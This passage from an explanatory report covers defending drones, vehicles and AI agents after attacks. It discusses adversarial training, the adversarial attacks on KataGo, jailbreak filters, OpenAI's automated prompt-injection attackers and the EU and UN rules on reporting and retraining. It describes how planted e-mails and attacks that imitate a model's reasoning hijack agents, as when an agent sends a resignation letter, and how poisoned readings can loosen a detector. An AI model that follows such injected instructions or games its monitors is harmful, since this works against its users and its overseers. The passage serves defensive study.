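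Comparing the versions takes time. Suppose 95% of deliveries succeed and the company wants to detect a fall to 94%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real fall. The new version then has to make about 4,200 deliveries. Fifty drones from the earlier fleet of 1,000 make 800 half-hour flights a day, so the trial takes just over five days, during which the other 950 drones remain vulnerable to the attack.

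### Filters, authority, retraining and hardware

The engineers can change four different things. The times in the table are rough.

| Change | What it alters | Time needed | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | what reaches the policy | hours to days | the known attack and close variants |
| Narrow authority | which actions the system may take | hours to days | any attack that needs the forbidden action |
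| Retrain | the policy itself | days to months | similar attacks, to an uncertain degree |
| Change hardware | what the system can observe | months to years | most attacks by one physical route |

Narrowing an agent's authority is fast and general, but it removes part of the service. An agent that can't make payments can't pay a thief, whatever text it reads, but it also can't pay the electricity bill. The restriction has to block the route the attack uses, since a ban on sending e-mails did not stop EchoLeak.

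An operator can use several of these measures in turn. The drone company might ban flights over the railway yard today, add a check on the satellite signal next week, and lift the ban once a retrained policy or a second antenna has passed its tests.

### Training against the worst case

Retraining on attacks is called adversarial training. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in a policy $\pi_\theta$, $x$ for a task, $\nu$ for an attack from some set $\mathcal{N}$, and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how badly the policy does. The aim is

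$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} L(\pi_\theta, x, \nu)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the loss under the most damaging attack on each task. The outer part adjusts the policy to make that loss small on average over tasks. Ordinary training leaves out the maximum, so rare but severe failures have little effect on the policy.

Nobody can calculate the maximum for a realistic system. Developers search for a strong attack $\hat\nu$, train the policy against it, and search again. Because

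$$L(\pi_\theta, x, \hat\nu) \le \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} L(\pi_\theta, x, \nu)$$

the loss they measure is only a lower bound on the worst case. If a retrained policy fails in 2% of tests against every known attack and in 90% against an attack nobody has tried, its worst-case failure rate is at least 90%.

### Opponents that win by lying down

Some early experiments on updating a policy after an attack used simulated robots that play games against each other. In one game, a runner wins by crossing a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took a runner that other researchers had trained over hundreds of millions of time steps, and trained a new blocker against it with less than 3% as many. The blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. The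 new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the contorted blocker but lost 78% against the normal one, which was worse than before. The adversary had therefore exploited the same information that helped the runner in ordinary games. The runner's readings were accurate, as with the tape on the stop sign, and the adversary controlled only its own body.

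Odd behaviour alone did not cause the falls, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The attack worked less well in a wrestling game when the robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the opponent's pose then consists of 15 numbers instead of 24, so an adversary has fewer to manipulate. But four-legged robots are probably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't confirm that explanation.

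The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity during normal games. Under this model, activity during the attack was extremely unlikely, slightly more so than activity against an opponent moving at random, so a detector could use this measure. In the wrestling game with humanoid robots, however, unfamiliar normal opponents produced activity as unlikely as a random opponent did, so the detector would raise false alarms about them.

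Retraining defended the runner against the known attack. When it was retrained only against the contorted blocker, that blocker's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal one. When it was retrained against both, it kept most of its skill, although the normal blocker now won 57% of games, up from just under half. Gleave and colleagues then trained new blockers against both retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first had, but they did so by lying on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. The researchers found this encouraging because the adversary now needed physical contact and could no longer win by confusing the runner.

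### The attacks on KataGo

The most thorough test of repeated updating used Go, a board game in which players place black and white stones to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when the research began, plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. More search steps per move make it stronger, and about 64 are enough to exceed human level.

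In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query the copy's network on any position but not read its weights. The first attacker, trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a fixed rule against such passes, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

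They then repeated the attack on the patched version and got a quite different result, the cyclic attack. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. It still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched KataGo using ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

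Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo and was not a stronger player overall. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

### Three defences and their new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against an updated network, even when the network used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 search steps by using a slightly different ring.

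Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later networks that had more of this training and tested two other defences. The second defence alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, and then the attacker trained against the new version.

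The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network evaluates a position by combining information from small neighbourhoods on the board, and its developer suspected that this caused its errors on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly. They did not train it on ring positions, so the experiment was more a test of the developer's explanation than of a repair.

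| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring and gift positions in training, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
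| Nine rounds of retraining | ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where the rules against repetition stop it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues also report headline win rates for ring attacks of 92% against the first defence and 90% against the second. An attacker's win rate generally falls as the program it is playing searches longer, so these figures mean little without the number of search steps.

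The attackers used much less compute than it took to train their victims. The gift attacker used 6% as much, the last attacker of the nine-round series 26%, and the separate attacker less than 5%. But the drop from 81% at 512 steps to 4% at 4,096 shows that the nine rounds gave some protection, because the original attacker had easily beaten the original KataGo at 4,096 steps.

Unlike people, the networks did not generalise from defending against one ring to defending against others, which differ only in details such as their size and the stones inside them. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that retraining changed the network's activity mainly in a few places linked to rings. With the type of network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same blind spot.

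### What carries over to other systems

Go should be an easy case for a defender, because an adversary has a limited number of legal moves and playing well against ordinary opponents doesn't conflict in principle with playing well against attackers. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect more open-ended systems to be harder to protect. It would be rash to trust a retrained drone or agent just because it resists an earlier attack. It also has to be tested against attackers trained against the new version.

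The win rates don't carry over to systems in operation. The Go attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a copy that never changed, and nobody blocked them for suspicious play. KataGo could also rely only on its own evaluation of the board, whereas a drone can check its readings against a second sensor or land, and ordinary software can stop an agent's payment. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

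### Filters built from one example

A developer may not have time to retrain a whole model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a defence can adapt after seeing only a few attacks. They studied jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that a language model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. Unlike in prompt injection, the adversary is the user, but the developer must likewise learn from a few cases.

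The researchers gave five defences one example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy for the defences to learn from. The best defence retrained a classifier that checks each request before the main model answers. On average over three models, it cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and that of altered versions, such as requests in Morse code after an example in a simpler cipher, by 93.6%. Without the imitations, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full number. A defence that used automatically written search patterns also worked well on the known strategies, but its effectiveness fell more on the altered ones.

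The altered versions were fixed in advance, so none came from an attacker who had studied the new classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that adversaries who know the update method may design attacks around it. The reported increase in refusals of harmless requests was small, but this is weak evidence. The classifier had trained on harmless requests from the same public collection used in the test, and a company's customers may write quite differently. The researchers had also set the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

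The method also requires somebody to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can find harmful answers after the model has given them. They consider rapid response better suited to cases where each failure does little harm.

### Continuous attack and retraining

Developers of software agents now generate attacks themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks on the agent in the company's Atlas browser, which can read pages and click for the user. In one internal test, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacking program planted an e-mail in a user's inbox that led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user wanted. TechInformed reported that OpenAI then shipped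 a model trained against the new class of attack. According to ITPro, the company keeps training new versions against its best automated attacker, focusing on attacks that currently work.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attacker that is itself a large model. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a main GPT-5 model. The attacker is allowed to change one tool result or a few files that the defender will read, and it is rewarded if the defender follows the planted instructions. The defender is rewarded for resisting and for finishing its original task, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. Both improve together, and OpenAI has used earlier versions of this attacker in training every main model since GPT-5.2.

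With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against several defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. Other automated attackers have the same problem. *PIPETTE* (2026), the paper behind the agent training described earlier, notes that recent ones avoid repetition by favouring different wording, but differently worded attacks may still use the same method. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an attacker designed to find substantially different attacks, because developers reuse the successful ones to train the next model.

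Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own written reasoning, so that the agent takes the planted plan for its own, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In tests on attacks, datasets and subject areas held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each group, and up to 89%. Under 4% of the new attacker's attempts succeeded on the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, and all the human-written attacks from that competition failed.

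OpenAI measured all of this itself, partly with its own attacker. Outsiders wrote the competition's attacks, but they wrote them against older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's tests, described earlier, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, since OpenAI's averages over attempts and Anthropic's counts a case as lost if any of 15 attempts works. Anthropic's result is closer to what a persistent adversary would achieve.

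### False data in the update

An adversary who knows that a system learns from attacks can try to influence what it learns. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites studies of several ways to do this, including poisoning rewards and training environments. The adversary may not need to do much, as the example of a simple drone detector shows.

Suppose the difference between the satellite position and a camera's estimate averages zero in normal flight, with a standard deviation of one metre. The detector raises an alarm above the mean plus three standard deviations, and each month the company recalculates this limit from all readings that caused no alarm. An adversary controls a share $p$ of the readings and always keeps them just below the current limit. Ignoring the few normal readings above the limit, it settles at

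$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{1-10p}} \text{ metres}$$

An adversary that falsifies 5% of the readings raises the limit from 3 to 4.2 metres. If it falsifies 10%, the limit never settles, rising to 4.2 metres after one update, 5.2 after two and nearly 10 after ten. None of the false readings causes an alarm.

The company can prevent this by keeping a set of trusted flights that later data cannot replace and having a person review any update that loosens the limit. It should also cap the share of readings that come from any one street.

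Rapid adaptation has the opposite weakness, because an adversary can make a filter too strict. Suppose a thief reports a fake "attack" that looks like a rival firm's invoices. If the developer generates 1,000 imitations of it and trains a classifier on them, the agent may start to reject the real invoices. The developer would catch this fake by trying to reproduce each reported attack before using it, since the invoice would not make the agent do anything wrong. Attacks that a developer generates in its own simulations are harder for outsiders to poison, but they don't include attacks that the developer's simulated attacker has failed to find.

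### Repairs that weaken something else

The runner that could no longer handle a normal blocker is an extreme case, but even small patches can weaken a policy. After Wang and colleagues added the rule about passing, the patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version without search, and 461 of 1,000 with it. They describe the two versions as about equally strong. But unless many games were drawn, a result this far below half in 2,000 games is unlikely to be chance, so the rule probably made KataGo slightly weaker.

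Forgetting is partly avoidable. In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo also beat all the earlier attackers when it had enough search. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to training data that still included games from every previous round. An operator can likewise keep old attacks and ordinary tasks in the training data, and use a separate set of both to test each new version. These tests cover only the situations someone thought to include, so a drone retrained to distrust sudden changes in position might pass every spoofing test and then react too slowly when a real gust pushes it towards a wall.

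### Whether faster updates are enough

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, told users the company was investing in "rapid response loops to stay ahead of our adversaries". The reasoning is that attacks will continue, but a defender who adapts faster than the attackers will still win.

Suppose the defender needs $T_d$ days to notice and repair an attack, and the adversary needs $T_a$ days to find the next one after each repair. The system is then vulnerable for a share of the time equal to

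$$\frac{T_d}{T_a + T_d}$$

If the adversary takes $T_a = 30$ days to develop an attack and the defender takes $T_d = 10$ days to detect and fix it, the system is exposed to a working attack 25% of the time. Cutting $T_d$ to two days lowers this to about 6%. But if the adversary develops the next attack while the current one still succeeds, the 25% rises to 33%. An adversary with several unused attacks in reserve can return the day after each repair. $T_d$ also includes the time before anybody notices the attack, which could be months if the attack is stealthy.

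In the nine-round series of Go experiments, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences against them, so repairing a policy takes relatively little computing once an attack is known. The small percentages given earlier seem to suggest that attacking takes less computing than defending, but they compare an attack with the victim's entire training, presumably including everything it learned about ordinary Go. The factor of 18 should matter more to a defender who has already trained the victim. However, a defender who wants to find attacks before an adversary does also needs the computing to train attackers.

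Frequent updates could also disrupt an adversary's preparations. The retuned ring attacker needed about 1,155 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 12 days on 100, so a weekly update would have changed its target before it finished. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences that change while the adversary is still learning. But much of the adversary's work might remain useful after an update. The last attacker of the nine-round series also beat every earlier version of KataGo, so owners who install updates late could be vulnerable to newer attackers too.

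The need for validation also makes it hard to update vehicles often. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. A weekly update would leave little time for that validation. Software agents are easier to update, but their developers don't find new attacks much earlier than outsiders do. OpenAI's attacker independently discovered the trick of imitating a model's reasoning at about the same time as outside researchers published it.

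The argument works best when each successful attack does little damage and somebody notices it quickly, but it fails when one success is enough to cause serious harm. If the 200 tricked agents in the earlier web page example all send out a password within an hour, a repair that afternoon protects only later agents. Requiring approval before an agent sends a password would have helped the first 200 as well.

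## What official rules require after deployment

Suppose a courier company runs 200 self-driving vans in a European city. In one week, three of them drift towards the kerb on the same riverside road and then recover. The company suspects a false satellite signal, but a software bug would explain the logs equally well. Most of the rules that apply bind the vans' manufacturer, so the courier company has few duties.

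### Attacks on cars and vans

The main rule for road vehicles is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes it uses to manage the risk of attacks. The certificate lasts at most three years. In the EU, the rule has applied to new types since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

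Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles continually until the last one of that type is off the road. They must be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy. Each type of vehicle must also provide data for investigating attempted or successful attacks, but the regulation does not specify which data. A van could therefore comply without storing the raw satellite signals that would help to distinguish spoofing from a bug.

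The manufacturer must report what it found to the approval authority at least once a year, or more often "if relevant". It must also confirm that its protective measures still work. The rules set no deadline for reporting a single attack. If the manufacturer reports every January and the vans drift in February, the authority might not hear about it for eleven months.

When a threat requires a response, the manufacturer must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. If an authority finds the response insufficient, it can withdraw the certificate, and the manufacturer may then lose its approval for the vehicles concerned.

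An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, including false satellite messages. For these, it prescribes that the vehicle verify that the messages it receives are authentic. Regular civil GPS signals can't be verified this way, so the manufacturer has to find another suitable measure, such as a consistency check. The annex suggests comparing data from different sources, but only as a measure that "could" help against falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed.

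Regulation 155's list of threats that manufacturers must assess does not include tape that makes a camera misread a stop sign. Manufacturers must also assess other relevant risks, but the regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer could argue that tape on a sign is not such a threat.

The regulation sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false-alarm rate, so it does not rule out a detector that raises false alarms as often as the worst ones described earlier. Authorities check the manufacturer's documents and test a sample of its measures on a vehicle. Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and shares them with the others through a secure database.

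### Retraining as a software update

UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021) regulates software updates separately. It defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system, so the numbers in a retrained neural network should count as software. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects any approved system, changes what the vehicle can do, or makes earlier test results invalid. The manufacturer must also record the purpose of the update, whether it asked for approval, and that the update passed its tests.

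If a change affects the vehicle's technical performance or its approval documents, the manufacturer must notify the authority that approved the vehicle. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or demand a further test report. A retrained model therefore doesn't automatically need new approval. An extra filter on the satellite position might need only a notification, while a new neural network that makes the vehicle brake later would probably need new tests.

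If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the van easier to trick in another way, as happened when researchers retrained the simulated runner. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must also be able to tell the vehicle's users, including a fleet manager's staff, what an update changes. So the courier company would learn about a repair even if it never learned what caused the drift.

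In the meantime, the company could keep the vans off the riverside road without seeking approval under either regulation, although its permit for driverless vehicles may have its own conditions.

Some details of the update rules are still unsettled. The UN forum for vehicle rules has adopted amendments to Regulation 156, with 42 votes in favour and none against, according to *UN R156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A later document on the site, also titled *UN R156*, covers questions about how the amended text applies to vehicles already registered.

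### The new rules on automated driving

Regulations 155 and 156 also cover vehicles with a human driver. On 24 June 2026, the same forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must now have a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A parallel text, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires simulated, track and road tests before release, and monitoring and reporting afterwards.

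The new rules could make it easier to report the drifting vans because they call for reports of safety-relevant occurrences. A van that heads for the kerb could count as one whatever the cause, so the manufacturer would not first have to decide whether it was attacked. The link between such reports and later repairs is looser. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a new explanation of reportable occurrences that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. The explanation was meant to clarify how reports lead to system updates, but it dropped the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation.

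Authorities in different countries may also need to warn each other. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to amend an older regulation, No. 157, so that authorities would have to upload information on remedial action to a shared database within 14 days.

All these duties depend on the manufacturer still existing. In May 2026 Germany asked the UN working group what should happen to vehicles on the road when their manufacturer closes down and can no longer monitor them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the manufacturer of its 200 vans went bankrupt, the courier company might have nobody to repair their software.

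### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. It excludes vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules and aircraft certified under EU aviation law. Many smaller delivery drones need no such certificate, so the Act probably covers them.

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a weakness that a malicious actor has used, according to "reliable evidence". The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either event, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes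 available for a vulnerability, and within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

A drone manufacturer that cannot prove an attack lacks the reliable evidence required for the first kind of report. For the second kind, it needs no such proof and only has to state in the early warning whether it suspects a malicious act. But the incident must have damaged, or be capable of damaging, the product's ability to protect important data or functions. Lawyers could disagree about whether a false signal from outside damages that ability when the drone's own software is intact.

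The manufacturer must report an event within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If an operator suspects something but doesn't tell the manufacturer for a month, the manufacturer may not have broken any rule. Article 15 lets anyone report an incident or a near miss voluntarily. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk.

The Act's main duties, including the duty to provide security updates, begin in December 2027. A substantial modification to a product will then require a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the rules. An update that only reduces a security risk will not normally count as a substantial modification.

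### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is the rule that comes closest to addressing manipulation. It requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. After a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

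However, these articles do not apply directly to the self-driving vans. Cars, ships' equipment and drones under aviation law are among the products whose sector rules are supposed to include the Act's requirements later. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The EU AI Act would apply to a software agent that ranks job applicants. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV and the agent ranks that CV first. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the developer, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The employer must also monitor the agent. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and stop using the agent.

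Serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, have a stricter deadline under Article 73. The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused it, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The provider doesn't need to know whether an adversary caused the failure. Manipulation that leads to a hundred applicants being rejected might count as a serious incident, even if a single manipulated ranking might not.

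A provider that retrains a system needs a new conformity assessment if the change was not planned in the first assessment and affects compliance or the system's purpose. If the system keeps learning, the provider can describe future changes in advance, and those changes do not require a new assessment, but a repair for an attack that does not exist yet would be hard to describe.

### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) requires autonomous weapons to work "against adaptive adversaries" and lists spoofing, jamming and decoys among the causes of failure. Designers must also guard against interference by outsiders. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must stop or ask its operator for further input. This fallback mode might not start if the weapon has a false position, because it could wrongly calculate that it is still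 within those limits.

After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, any further change requires new testing to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must repeat earlier software tests and look for new states the system can enter. Autonomous weapons that need approval by senior officials must be reviewed again if their algorithms or the countermeasures expected from adversaries change substantially. An enemy's new spoofing method could therefore trigger a review even if nobody had changed the weapon.

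The directive excludes unarmed drones, so it would not cover a reconnaissance aircraft like the one lost over Iran. It also does not require the military to tell the public about a manipulated weapon.

### Guidance on software agents

Most office agents are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, and official advice on protecting them is voluntary. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that operators log what their systems and users do and search the logs for unexpected behaviour. It also recommends treating a major update as a new model and repeating the security tests. David C's post for the NCSC, discussed earlier, also recommends limiting what a tricked agent could do.

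In the United States, NIST staff advised testers in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) to adapt their attacks to each model and to count repeated attempts. In their own test with AgentDojo, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. NIST was still asking developers basic questions a year later, so binding rules with precise technical requirements would probably have been premature.

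Agencies from several countries, including the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for factories, power plants and similar sites. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions there. The document's advice is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

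### One suspicion under five sets of rules

The table compares operators who suspect manipulation but cannot prove it.

| System | Who must be told, and how soon | Does a retrained model need fresh approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving van, Regulation 155 and Regulation 156 | the manufacturer tells the approval authority, at least yearly | the authority decides after a notification |
| Small delivery drone, Cyber Resilience Act | the manufacturer tells a national team and ENISA within 24 hours, if the incident is severe | usually not, for a pure security update |
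| Hiring agent, AI Act from December 2027 | the employer tells the provider and the authority without undue delay, if it sees a risk | yes, if the change is substantial and unplanned |
| Armed autonomous drone, Directive 3000.09 | no outside body | new tests, and sometimes a new senior review |
| Ordinary office agent, voluntary guidance | nobody | no |

The courier company may have its own reporting duty under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers medium-sized and large courier services. Such companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and state whether they suspect a malicious act. Three vans drifting and recovering would probably not count as significant, but a crash or a halt to the whole service might. Rules on accidents or aviation safety can require further reports.

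In any case, the company would be wise to tell the manufacturer at once. The manufacturer may have seen the same drift in other fleets' vans, and it has engineers who could reproduce the error.

### Evidence on compliance and effect

Vehicle cybersecurity rules have already affected which cars are for sale. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol-engined Macan in the EU because its electronics did not comply. This shows that manufacturers take the approval requirement seriously, but it does not show that approved cars detect attacks.

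Audits provide only limited evidence that a company's attack detection works. The Vehicle Certification Agency says it bases its assessments on the manufacturer's management systems and on interviews. A certificate therefore shows that a company has suitable processes, but its detector may still be poor. At a UN working group session in September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of other countries' certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

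Regulation 155 doesn't require anyone to publish the yearly reports, so outsiders can't use them to count attacks or learn how long a "reasonable timeframe" is in practice. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act could eventually allow better measurements, because they record when a manufacturer learned of an incident and when it had a fix. They would still leave out the time before an operator told the manufacturer about its suspicion.
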